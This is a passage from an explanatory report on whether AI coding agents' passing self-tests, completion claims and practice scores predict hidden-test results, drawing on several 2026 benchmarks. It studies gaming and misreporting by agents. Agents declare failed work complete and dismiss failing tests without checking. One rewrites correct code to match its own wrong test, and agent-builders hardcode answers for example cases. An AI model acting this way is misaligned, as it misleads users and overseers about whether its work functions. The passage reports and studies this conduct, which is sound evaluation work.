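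Repairs were almost as successful in the other cases. Within ten attempts, every combination of agent and language reached a success rate of at least 94%, and most repairs took no more than three attempts. An agent that tests its project on a machine like the target can therefore correct most of these mistakes itself, but if the test machine already has the missing library, the agent won't see an error that prompts it to fix the problem.

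### Agents that choose different packages

Vangala and Malik also measured how far two agents agree on the packages for the same task. They divided the number of packages on both declared lists by the number on at least one of them:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If one agent declares pandas and numpy, and another declares numpy and scipy, they share one of three packages and *J* is about 33%. The lowest average was 7%, between Codex and Gemini on JavaScript. Agreement was highest on Python, but every pair of agents averaged below 50%.

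The researchers also ran Claude Code three times on each task, and it never produced the same list all three times. Average agreement between runs was between 7% and 14%, depending on the language.

Lists with low agreement can still be correct. One program can read a spreadsheet with pandas and another with Python's standard library, and both can work. If one agent declares a single package and the other none, *J* is zero, even if the difference is trivial. Because the lists vary, an approved list of packages has to be checked again whenever an agent regenerates the project. Some of the variety is unnecessary. On tasks that the researchers judged solvable with the standard library alone, Claude Code still added outside packages about 92% of the time.

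The paper's abstract says that newer agents show "no meaningful improvement", but the experiment doesn't compare older and newer versions of any agent. Comparing its results with those from 2025 doesn't settle the question either. Claude Code's first-attempt success on Java fell from 80% to 18%, and Gemini's on Python from 100% to 32%, but the tasks were different. The later prompt also required an exact version number for every package, which gave agents more chances to name versions that don't exist or don't work together.

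### Live services, real data and load

Testing on a clean machine reveals missing packages, but that machine is not the target environment. In the 2025 study, 14 of the 95 unsuccessful projects started but needed a database or another outside service to work fully. Counting them as successes would raise the overall success rate from 68.3% to 73%, though nobody tested whether they would have worked with the service connected. Vangala and Malik avoided the problem by choosing only tasks that need no outside services or passwords, so their results don't cover software that depends on payment providers, mail servers or production databases.

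Zhou and colleagues came closer with 22 groups of connected projects, such as a server and its client. SetupX fully set up 6 groups and Qwen Code, a general coding agent, fully set up 1, although each earned a grade of "full" or "mostly" on 17. The grades depended on whether each project was installed with consistent dependencies and whether its tests could be loaded, so a group could get full marks even if its projects never exchanged correct data.

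Tests with small inputs can also miss problems that appear at full scale. The 64 training examples in DeployBench's AdaLoRA test are enough to show that the components work together, but a full training run could still exhaust the machine's memory. None of these studies tested a program with as many requests as real users would send, or with data as irregular as real customer records.

The signup service could pass a clean-machine test. SQLite comes with Python, the other packages are on the list, and the program would start and store its ten well-formed user records. The test would miss the error that the visitor with the 300-character link gets in production, because the clean machine doesn't have the company's PostgreSQL database either.

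## Self-tests compared with hidden tests

To measure how reliable a passing self-test is, researchers need results from both the agent's last self-test and hidden tests of the same work. Large benchmarks from 2026 provide both for thousands of requests.

### Features that grow in stages

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 features from 53 open-source projects. The researchers, most of them at Tencent, took each feature from its project's history and divided it into 2 to 10 stages, 263 in all. In one example, the first stage adds a function that starts a job, the second adds one that also waits for the job to finish, and the third lets users supply files.

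For each stage, the agent gets a specification describing the required behaviour and listing the exact names, inputs and error messages to use. It works for up to four hours in a container that has the necessary packages but no network, and stops when it considers the stage done. The researchers then run hidden fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the requested change and pass after a correct one, along with tests of existing behaviour. They don't tell the agent the results or repair its mistakes. The next specification arrives in the same conversation, and the agent builds on whatever code it left. The setup resembles a developer requesting one extension after another without trying any of them.

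Agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features passed hidden tests of the whole feature. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%.

### How much a pass raises the odds

Ten agents each attempted 263 stages, which gave 2,630 results. Three language models read the record of each stage and judged how the agent's last test run ended, among other things. The majority's answer was used. One of the researchers labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them about the last test result in 91% of cases.

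| How the stage ended | Stages | Passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests | Failed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing self-test | 1,941 (73.8%) | 1,023 (52.7%) | 918 |
| Failing self-test | 367 (14.0%) | 166 (45.2%) | 201 |
| No test run, or no clear result | 322 (12.2%) | 137 (42.5%) | 185 |
| All stages | 2,630 | 1,326 (50.4%) | 1,304 |

Several of these counts are worked out from published percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

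Nearly half of the passing self-tests were false greens. To find out what a pass was worth, compare how often it occurred on right and wrong code. Agents ended 1,023 of the 1,326 right stages on a passing self-test, or 77.1%, and 918 of the 1,304 wrong ones, or 70.4%. The likelihood ratio, by which a pass multiplies the odds that the code is right, is therefore

0.771 / 0.704 ≈ 1.1

Before looking at the self-test, a user would give a stage a 50.4% chance of being right. A pass raises that chance to 52.7%. A pass on the earlier hypothetical check, with a ratio of about 2.4, would have raised it to about 71%.

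The figures differ between agents, but no agent's self-tests were a strong signal.

| | All stages: right | Stages that ended on a passing self-test | Right after a passing self-test | Right after a failing self-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.4% | 70.3% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.5% | 81.0% | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.3% | 77.9% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.4% | 97.3% | 49.6% | 20.0% |
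| Kimi K3 | 42.2% | 67.7% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.3% | 62.4% | 41.5% | 32.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was right about equally often whether its last test passed or failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash ended almost every stage on a pass, so a pass did little to distinguish one stage from another. Its 20.0% figure comes from fewer than 20 stages.

The stages that end on a failing test could simply be harder. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues compared different agents on the same stage. In the 161 stages where some agents ended on a pass and others on a failure, an average of 52.9% of those with a pass were right, still only five points more than the 47.9% of those with a failure.

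These figures cover only the last self-test, after the agent has fixed the problems its earlier tests revealed. If a test exposes a crash and the agent fixes it, the figures record only the pass. Testing may therefore have improved the code considerably, even though the final pass is poor evidence to the user that the code works.

### Building on a mistake nobody noticed

Passing self-tests looked much less reliable after a failed stage. In 713 of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent's last self-test passed, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests. Among stages that followed a successful one and also ended with a passing self-test, 71.3% passed the hidden tests.

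Wang and colleagues conclude that the self-test is least reliable right after a failure. A stage that passes its self-test is indeed least likely to be right then, but mainly because fewer stages are right to begin with. The tests were about as informative after a failure as after a success. After a failure, 22.6% of all stages were right, and a pass raised the chance by about two points, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. After a successful stage, 70.2% of all stages were right, compared with 71.3% of those that passed, a ratio of about 1.05. A user could therefore learn far more by checking whether the previous stage worked than from the agent's latest test result.

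Suppose the company next asks the signup agent to add a password reset. The agent's code still treats Ana@example.com and ana@example.com as two people. The agent tests the reset with one lower-case address, and the test passes. A hidden test would fail if Ana signed up with a capital A and requested the reset with a lower-case one. The reset code itself may be correct, but it relies on the faulty signup code. The researchers found inherited defects of this general kind in 72.9% of the failed later stages.

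In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent didn't notice the earlier error. When agents did notice one, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases, so the main problem was detection. They had little reason to look for errors, because nobody had told them anything was wrong and their self-tests rarely rechecked earlier stages.

### Failing self-tests that agents dismissed

Agents ended 367 stages on a failing self-test. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. Running the same test on the stage's starting code would show whether it already failed there, but the agent had done this before saying so in only 23 of the 321 stages (7.2%).

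Many of the dismissals may have been right. Nearly half of the stages that ended on a failing self-test passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, and real projects often contain tests that already fail. But an agent that hasn't run the test on the starting code is guessing when it dismisses a failure. If that code came from the agent's previous stage, a failure that was already there may still be the agent's mistake.

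A failing self-test was also weak evidence of wrong code. It occurred in 12.5% of right stages and 15.4% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. A user who rejected all 367 stages with a failing self-test would have discarded about 166 that passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests.

### Tests that covered every requirement and still missed

Poor coverage explains only part of this. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion in the specification. These stages passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% for stages where the checks exercised only some criteria. Coverage predicted hidden-test results better than self-test results did. Among agents on the same stage, the gap between full and partial coverage was about 12 points, more than twice the gap between passing and failing self-tests.

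Still, 45% of the stages with full coverage failed. A test can cover the right requirement but check for the wrong result, as the signup agent's duplicate-address test did. The researchers found 239 stages where the hidden tests failed even though the agent was not building on an earlier failure, its checks covered every criterion, and its last self-test passed. They attributed 54.4% of these to wrong logic or a misread specification, and 24.3% to a missed case or an incomplete implementation.

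To check whether the hidden tests demanded things the agent could not have known, one of the researchers examined the first failed expectation in a random sample of 60 such stages. All 60 expectations had a basis in what the agent could read. A specification stated the expected result explicitly in 34 cases, and the result followed from the specifications in 12 and from the project's existing code in 14. This was one person's judgement of his own team's benchmark, made after the team had removed seven defective tasks from its candidates.

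In 236 of the 1,304 failed stages, the hidden tests didn't compile against the agent's code, and the agent was responsible in 228 of those. The most common reason was an interface that didn't match the specification, such as a missing function or an input of the wrong type. A self-test might not reveal the mismatch, because the agent can write it to call the names its own code uses. Of the missing names, 44.1% appeared in the current specification and 30.5% in an earlier one.

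### Requests that agents usually get right

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* shows how useful self-tests are when an agent's work is usually correct. Ten agents worked through 280 series of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began in a new conversation, with the code left by the previous request. After each request, hidden tests checked whether the new behaviour was correct and whether the agent had broken anything that worked before.

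The agents made 55,487 submissions in their first attempts at each series, and ran a test program before 97% of them. Overall, 8.6% of submissions introduced a new failure. Among submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% did. The likelihood ratio is

(91.7 / 8.3) / (91.4 / 8.6) ≈ 1.04

So a passing self-test was even less informative than in FeatureArc, yet the work was acceptable after about 92% of passes, compared with 53% in FeatureArc. The difference comes almost entirely from the agents' higher overall success rate. A team whose agents mostly get easy requests could see many self-tests pass on good code, conclude that the tests are reliable, and then be badly misled when the requests become harder.

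The 8.6% includes only new failures. In another 18% of requests, the agent introduced no new failure, but at least one from an earlier request remained. Of the submissions that introduced a new failure, 59% came after passing runs.

The paper also examines a sample of 300 failed and 300 accepted submissions from earlier runs with five models. The agent's last test run had passed before 78.0% of the failed submissions and 73.0% of the accepted ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A passing run was followed by a claim of success in 61.3% of the failed submissions and 49.7% of the accepted ones. The claim probably didn't make the code worse. Harder requests may explain part of the second difference, and some models write a closing statement more often than others.

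In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions (14.3%), the agent's own output named a test that later failed in the hidden run, and its last mention of that test still showed a failure. Agents can see such failures before submitting because the hidden run includes tests that are already in the project. The true number may be higher, since agents often display only a summary such as "2 failed". The agents in these cases had the right evidence and submitted anyway, so these were not false greens in the strict sense.

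Most failures gave no such warning. In one series of requests on cleo, a Python library for command-line programs, GPT-5.6 added three decorators (labels that a programmer puts above a function to change how it is used), each of which could register a command on its own. The next request asked for a way to stack all three on one function. Working in a new conversation, the agent saw from the project's history that the decorators were recent and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote them, tested the stacked form and reported that all 41 application tests passed. But two of the decorators no longer worked alone, and two hidden tests from the earlier request failed. The agent could not run those tests because nobody had added them to the project.

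### Reports of completion

A user may see only the agent's final message, not the test output. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) compared such messages with hidden test results on much larger requests. Its benchmark has 69 tasks with 574 steps, each with a time limit of two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it through four later versions of the language. After each step, a verifier script builds the program from the agent's source code and runs its checks, and the step fails if any check fails. Nine models made four attempts at each task.

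The models failed 65% of steps. The researchers sampled 2,157 steps and had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the agents' closing messages, without showing it which model wrote them or whether the step had passed. Agents reported the work as complete and named no problem in 73% of passed steps and 52% of failed steps. Such a report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (0.73 / 0.52), somewhat better than the self-tests in the other two benchmarks. But 57% of the steps reported this way had failed.

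| | All steps: passed | Steps reported complete: passed | Likelihood ratio of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 74% | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 62% | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 14% | 18% | 1.3 |
| All nine models | 35% | 43% | 1.4 |

The ratios in the last column are calculated from the published rates. The two Claude models' reports were more useful partly because they disclosed problems more often. Claude Opus 5.5 named a gap in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model exceeded 37%.

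Some of the false reports are less serious than they look. In 18 of the 69 tasks, the agent had to make a library faster, and it passed only if its version beat the researchers' own solution. About 88% of the failed steps in these tasks produced correct output but were too slow. An agent that called such a step complete had often made the library faster, but not by enough. The paper doesn't separate the reports by type of task, so the rate of false reports for software with incorrect output is unknown.

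*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) found that an agent can also signal doubt by not submitting anything. On 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run and solved 44%. Gemini submitted a fix in only 70% of runs and solved 50% of all runs, so about 71% of its submissions were correct. Both models are old now, but the comparison suggests that a model's submissions are more trustworthy when it sometimes declines to submit.

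### Why agents stopped

Running out of time explains few of the failures in Multi-step SWE. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In 26% of failed steps, the agent listed specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

According to Zeng and colleagues, agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 had to build a CSS layout engine, the part of a web browser that works out where everything on a page goes. CSS can "float" a box to one side so that text runs around it. The engine passed every public test but gave floating boxes the wrong size. Only 2 of the public tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. The agent had relied on supplied tests that barely covered a difficult part of the specification, rather than writing a bad test itself.

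In other failed runs, agents trusted their own tests or older code over the document they were supposed to follow. Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server whose MOVE command takes two inputs in an order set by a published standard, which was in the agent's workspace. The agent had written a test with the inputs reversed, and it changed the correct code to match the test. In a task on PDAL, a library for three-dimensional scan data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. The agent accepted the result because the previous version's code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

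Successful runs of the same steps tended to use an outside reference. On a task to build software for encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 assembled BoGo, an established conformance test program, from packages available on its machine and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failed run by Gemini 4 Argon tested only against OpenSSL, a widely used implementation. OpenSSL is also an outside reference, but working with one other program is a weaker test than following the standard in all the cases BoGo tries. These are selected examples, and the researchers don't report how often successful and failed runs used outside references.

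Testing for longer may not help. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed about 6,000 bug-fixing runs by open models and tested the intermediate versions of each fix. When Qwen3.6-27B worked in a simple agent program, 42% of the cost of its runs came after its first passing self-test. It ran an average of 18 more commands, many of them further tests, and in 80 to 87% of cases submitted the fix it already had. On 386 new runs, stopping once the same fix had passed twice would have saved 23% of the cost and lowered the share of solved issues by 1.0 percentage point, although the sample was too small to rule out a loss of more than two points.

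### What hidden tests cannot settle

Hidden tests contain mistakes too, although all these comparisons treat them as the right answer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by experienced software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

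Some hidden tests required a particular implementation that the instructions didn't mention, or enforced requirements that the instructions left out. Correct work fails such tests, which makes the agent's passing self-test look like a false pass. Other hidden tests covered too little, so incomplete work passed. The engineers identified low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

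BOBA has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It used one language model to classify all 4,787 new failures and a second to rerun the 1,733 that the first had flagged as possibly the benchmark's fault or could not explain. The second model attributed 795, about 17% of all the failures, to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. Another attempt or model had passed almost all of these requests, so it was usually possible to pass the tests. Errors like these make self-tests look less informative than they are, because some of the self-test passes counted as false were correct. They are unlikely to explain a ratio as low as 1.04 on their own, because most of the failures remain when they are removed.

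The environment is a more basic limit on hidden tests. FeatureArc and BOBA both give the agent a prepared container with the necessary packages, and validate their hidden tests in containers built from the same image. These tests can reveal a misread requirement or a missed case, but not a difference between the container and a production server.

*GameSWE* (2026) comes closer to a target environment. Agents wrote code for video games without access to the games, so they checked their work with syntax checks, text searches and mocks built on their own assumptions. The hidden tests ran inside the live game. Of 1,050 attempts, 617 failed. In 427 of those, the game loaded the agent's code, and the failure appeared during loading or in the later tests. Agents submitted 432 of the failed attempts as complete, and in at least 191 they said in their final message that their checks had passed or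 that they had verified the work. Because no agent could run the game, the benchmark doesn't show how many of these errors agents would have avoided with access to it.

### Working code that maintainers would reject

A change can pass good functional tests and still be unsuitable for the project. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds a second set of tests for the kind of constraints a code reviewer would impose. The agents had received these constraints with the task. Four models produced 644 fixes that passed the functional tests, and 221 of them (34.3%) violated at least one constraint.

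In 2025, staff at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, manually reviewed 15 changes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for tasks from two large open-source projects. None was ready to merge, including the four that passed the original developers' tests. The sample was small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

METR's larger follow-up study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), addresses both problems. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. To measure how strict or inconsistent they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They would have merged only 68% of these.

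METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the benchmark's hidden tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for their strictness.

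Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, and are weak evidence about whether the software works. Others are more relevant to self-tests, because the maintainers found that a change had passed the hidden tests but didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. The maintainers reviewed the changes without the projects' usual automated tests, so they may have missed some faults and imagined others. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after the first review.

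## Scores on practice cases compared with hidden conditions

The hidden tests in the previous section return only a pass or a fail. Much engineering work has no such cutoff, because a database can always be a little faster or a building a little cheaper. In such work, an agent has to judge how well its result will do in conditions it hasn't seen. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the evidence available during the work overstates the final result.

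### Scoring the same work twice

OWE-Bench comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write tasks for AI developers. Its 26 tasks cover software, machine learning, scientific computing and physical engineering. An agent might speed up a database, train a small language model to solve chess puzzles or design concrete buildings. The agent gets a starting solution, documentation and practice cases, such as sample workloads or example drawings. It has 4 to 18 hours to work. Fourteen models attempted every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 trials.

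After each trial, the researchers froze the submitted files and scored them on hidden cases. They did this offline and away from the agent's workspace, without any packages the agent had installed. Where possible, they also scored the same files on the provided cases, using the same formula:

score = (*r* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*)

Here *r* is the task's own measure of performance, *b* is its value at the starting point, and *c* is an estimate of the best attainable value. The researchers limited the score to between 0 and 1 and reported it in points out of 100, so a solution halfway between the starting point and the estimated best gets 50 points. The deployment gap is the score on the provided cases minus the score on the hidden ones.

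The researchers supplied the practice cases, so the gap between practice and hidden scores does not directly measure the agents' own checks. Agents could add their own tests and simulations, which the researchers examined separately.

### How large the gap was

Cole and colleagues measured the gap between scores on the provided cases and scores on the hidden ones for 21 tasks. They left out five others. Four of these require forecasting the hidden cases themselves, so there is nothing to score on the provided cases, and the fifth was too expensive to run again.

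| | Tasks | Score on provided cases | Score on hidden cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 |
| Machine learning | 5 | 45.3 | 30.1 | 15.2 |
| Scientific computing | 3 | 35.8 | 13.4 | 22.4 |
| Physical engineering | 5 | 39.2 | 26.2 | 13.0 |
| All | 21 | 43.4 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

The scores on provided cases are calculated by adding the published gap to the hidden score.

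Two tasks raise the average gap considerably. In one, the agent has to recognise faulty bearings from the vibrations of machines it has no data on, and in the other it fills in cloud-covered parts of satellite images from new regions. In both, the provided cases differ from the hidden ones by design, and the gaps were 67 and 70 points. Without these two tasks, the average gap is about 12 points.

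The gap can be large even when the researchers draw the provided and hidden cases in the same way. It was 54 points on one such software task, which is to compress a record of database changes into a short script that reproduces them. Across the nine tasks with cases drawn this way, the gap averaged 10.6 points. It was no more than 3.1 points on five of them, so the score on the provided cases was often accurate.

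In software tasks, speed or size generally counts only if the output is correct, so a fast program that gives a wrong answer can score zero. Of the 896 attempts at software tasks, 134 (about one in seven) passed every development check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

The gap also varied by model, from 10 to 22 points for thirteen of them to 35 for Gemini 4 Argon. In one task, an agent writes programs that rebuild machine parts from technical drawings. Argon's best attempt reproduced two of the example parts perfectly. On hidden parts of the same kinds, it scored 0.14 out of 1 for a flange, which had the wrong outline, and zero for a bracket. Ranking the models by their scores on the provided cases would have moved Argon from eighth place to fifth.

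Cheating explains little of the gap between practice and hidden scores. The researchers found attempts to exploit the scoring in 38 of the 2,912 trials (1.3%), and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Harder hidden cases explain some of the gap. On the concrete-building task, for example, the agents' gap was larger than that of the best-known designs, and about half of the difference arose because large buildings count for more in the hidden set.

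The figures are a limited guide to ordinary work because of how the researchers chose tasks. About 400 candidate tasks passed the automated checks, but the researchers accepted only 26. They rejected a task if a leading agent's average score was at least two thirds of the way from the starting score to the estimated best. This keeps hidden scores low. It may also widen the gap between practice and hidden scores, because it tends to exclude tasks on which agents do well on both. The 18-point gap is therefore an average for difficult tasks, and a company shouldn't subtract it from its own agents' scores.

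### What agents expected

A gap between scores on the provided and hidden cases does less harm if the agent allows for it. To find out whether agents do, Cole and colleagues gave each model the instructions and the log of its own finished run, and asked it to forecast both scores. They told the model that the two sets of cases differ and asked it to name the main risk.

All fourteen models still overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average. They expected their hidden scores to be 5.5 points lower than their scores on the provided cases, but the real gap was more than three times as large. Underestimating this gap accounts for about 12 of the 21 points, and the remaining 9 or so come from overestimating the score on the provided cases. The models also gave a range they considered 80% likely to contain the hidden score. The score fell within that range in 55% of runs and below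 it in almost all the others.

These forecasts came from a fresh call to the model after the run, so they may differ from what the agent would have predicted when it submitted. But the estimates agents made during their runs were no better. Claude Opus 5.5 read every log, without seeing the hidden scores, and found an estimate by the agent in 89% of runs. These estimates were 25 points too high on average.

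The 25 points come closer to measuring self-built checks than the deployment gap does, but they still mix several kinds of evidence. The reader used the agent's last stated expectation if there was one, otherwise the last result of a check the agent had built, and if there was neither, its last score on the provided cases.

### Choosing the best of several attempts

The provided cases were much more useful for comparing attempts. A team that runs an agent eight times but can deliver only one result could pick one at random or pick the one that scored highest on the provided cases. Cole and colleagues compared both choices with the attempt that did best on the hidden cases, which nobody could have identified in advance.

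| | Random attempt | Best on provided cases | Best in hindsight | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 tasks | 25.8 | 32.2 | 38.0 | 52% |
| Software tasks | 27.6 | 32.5 | 42.3 | 34% |
| Aircraft design | 29.1 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 83% |
| Bearing faults | 33.1 | 33.1 | 43.9 | 0% |

The first three columns are average scores on the hidden cases. Choosing by the provided cases raised the average by 6.4 points, about half of the possible 12.2. It helped on 20 of the 21 tasks, and also on new aircraft flights and new buildings that the researchers generated afterwards.

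Development scores can therefore rank attempts well even when they are far too high. If every attempt scores 20 points too high, the best one still ranks first. The ranking fails when the provided cases can't separate good attempts from bad ones. On the bearing task, every attempt got a perfect score on the provided cases, so choosing by that score was no better than choosing at random. In general, tasks with larger gaps had less reliable rankings.

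This result is more favourable than the one in FeatureArc, where a passing self-test barely changed the odds that the code was right. One likely reason is that a score can distinguish between two attempts that would both pass a test. Another is that this result compares attempts at the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

Agents were also good at choosing among their own versions within a run. On average, the version they submitted scored less than two points below their best one.

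Still, a team with a fixed amount of time should be careful about splitting it between attempts. On five tasks, the researchers compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, submitting whichever half-length run scored better on the provided cases. The submitted run was also the better of the two on the hidden cases in 69% of pairs, but the full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average.

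### Why more checking did not help

Telling agents to check more should help if they overestimated their work because they checked too little. Cole and colleagues tested this with 192 finished solutions to the concrete-building task and to a task about arranging a program's functions in memory. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had produced the solutions, got one more hour to improve each of them, once with an ordinary instruction and once with an instruction to validate. The second instruction was to measure every change against the existing solution on the provided cases and to resubmit the original if nothing proved better.

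The agents did become more cautious, resubmitting the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the ordinary instruction. But the average hidden score differed by only −0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 1.7). The cautious agents made the solution worse about as often (23% of runs, compared with 25%) and improved it less often (35%, compared with 54%).

Across both instructions, 92 runs ended with a worse solution. In 80 of them, the score on the provided cases stayed level or rose, so checking more carefully against those cases would not have shown that the solution had got worse.

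The experiment covered two tasks, and each extra hour was a new run that started with the earlier run's solution but not its notes. The instruction referred to the provided cases, so the experiment tested only one kind of checking. An instruction to look for different cases might have worked better.

The researchers' analysis of failed attempts suggests that the agents needed different cases. They read one model's eight attempts at each of the seven tasks where scores on the provided cases were least useful for choosing between attempts. In five of the seven, the main failure was that the agent never ran a necessary test on anything like the hidden cases. GPT-6.1 Sol, asked to speed up a small Python interpreter, wrote shortcuts for individual practice programs and measured its speed only on those programs. Claude Opus 5.5 built a data store but never tested it with a full-size first batch,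 which was unusually large at a million rows. On the bearing task, Sol tuned its solution on its own simulator of faulty machines, which was far easier than the real hidden machines.

Agents also leave gaps when their only task is to write tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Vechev, 2026) had agents write test suites from detailed specifications of 165 applications. Even the best agents' suites caught fewer than 60% of the faults deliberately added to the programs, and the suites often lacked the relevant combinations of inputs.

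Self-built checks can still be useful. In the tasks where agents rebuild parts from drawings or scans, most of the delivered programs compare the part they have built with the input and use the result to correct it. When Cole and colleagues disabled this comparison in 16 of Sol's programs, the hidden score fell by about 26 points and the score on the provided cases fell by about 47. The comparison had therefore raised both scores but also widened the gap between them.

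### Designing an aircraft without the final simulator

The aircraft task is the closest OWE-Bench comes to a self-built environment. The agent must design an electric model aircraft that can fly three kinds of mission. It gets a working design, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code, and it can measure individual parts on a limited test bench. It can't run the final evaluation, so it writes its own models of the physics, uses them to improve the design, and tests the result in a limited number of practice flights. Claude Opus 5.5 used twelve practice flights in every run of the time-limit experiment. Afterwards, a private simulator tests the submitted aircraft under 34 hidden conditions, which vary the wind and make small changes to how the aircraft is built.

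As with SQLite in the signup example, the agent's physics models may leave out something that matters in the simulator. Because of this model gap, a change that improves the design's results in those models can make it fly worse in the simulator.

Across the fourteen models, the designs averaged 42.3 points in the practice conditions and 29.1 in the hidden ones, a gap of 13.2. That gap is smaller than the average for all tasks, even though the practice flights differ from the hidden ones by design. Both scores come from the researchers' evaluation, so the gap doesn't measure how wrong the agents' own physics models were. Only one of the 112 attempts, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the estimated best score.

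As the table above shows, practice scores were a very good guide to which designs were better. Choosing the best of eight attempts by practice score raised the hidden score from 29.1 to 50.1.

The practice flights also influenced when agents stopped. In runs with limits of four or eight hours, Opus typically submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes after the last flight, often with hours to spare. In one run it explained that it had "no flight tests remaining, so more changes would be hard to validate". This was a sensible reason to stop, because Opus could have checked further changes only against its own physics models.

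Opus scored higher when it was told it had more time, even with the same flight allowance. Its average hidden score rose by 14.3 points when it was told it had eight hours instead of four, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The score rose by another 10.8 points when it was told it had sixteen. Opus presumably made better use of the time around the flights, which would include work on its own models. GLM-5.3 worked for about as long and scored about the same whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

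These results suggest that an environment the agent builds can be useful if the agent can occasionally compare it with the real one. They don't prove it, because no group of agents had to work without its own physics models. The private simulator only approximates real flight, and nobody built the aircraft.

### Agents that build other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps on a different kind of task, in which a coding agent builds another agent for a particular job, such as translating scientific papers or answering questions about a database. In ten of the benchmark's 25 tasks, the builder starts with an empty folder, a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit its work up to ten times, and each time it gets a score and comments on the examples. The finished agent then runs on six unseen cases, which include requirements that the examples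 don't cover. A language model scores each result out of 100.

Radar Digital's news article *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) reports that systems with scores above 90 averaged 9.9 on unseen tests. Both figures are in the paper, but they cover only 11 of the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, those whose last score on the examples was at least 90. Selecting attempts for high example scores makes the gap look larger than it usually is.

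All 50 attempts averaged 11.2 on the unseen cases, so the 39 that scored below 90 on the examples must have averaged about 11.6. The attempts that scored at least 90 were therefore no better on average than the rest. The attempts came from different models and tasks, so this isn't as clean a comparison as choosing among eight attempts in OWE-Bench, but two examples seem too few to rank the results.

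A second experiment gives a fairer measure of the gap. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, built all ten agents, and each agent had more time per case. The agents averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases, with a gap on every task. One agent, which proves mathematical theorems, scored 100 on the examples and 16.7 on the unseen cases. The model also powered the finished agents and judged their results, so its judging errors affect both averages.

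Some builders wrote code specifically for the examples. Qwen3.6 built a database analysis agent that recognised phrases from its two example requests and ran queries prepared for them. The agent's final score on the examples was 96 points, but it failed all six unseen cases, five of them within a hundredth of a second. Other agents crashed or rejected valid input. In the main experiment, 157 of the 270 recorded runs on unseen cases produced no valid result.

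In the benchmark's five optimisation tasks, the builder improves a working agent. The researchers drew the development and unseen cases for these tasks from the same pool, so different sources can't explain the gap between the scores. The improved agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the development cases but only 1.8 on the unseen ones. Part of this difference arises because the researchers kept the version that scored highest on a small set of development cases, and the highest of several scores is partly due to luck.

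Wang and colleagues also tried telling builders to write at least six cases of their own, structured differently from the examples, and to run the agent on them. This is closer to what the failed attempts in OWE-Bench lacked. The average score on unseen cases rose from 39.2 to 48.9 for an agent that translates papers and from 29.6 to 31.2 for one that makes slides. With only three attempts per condition, both changes could be due to chance.

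### Vouching for code that never ran

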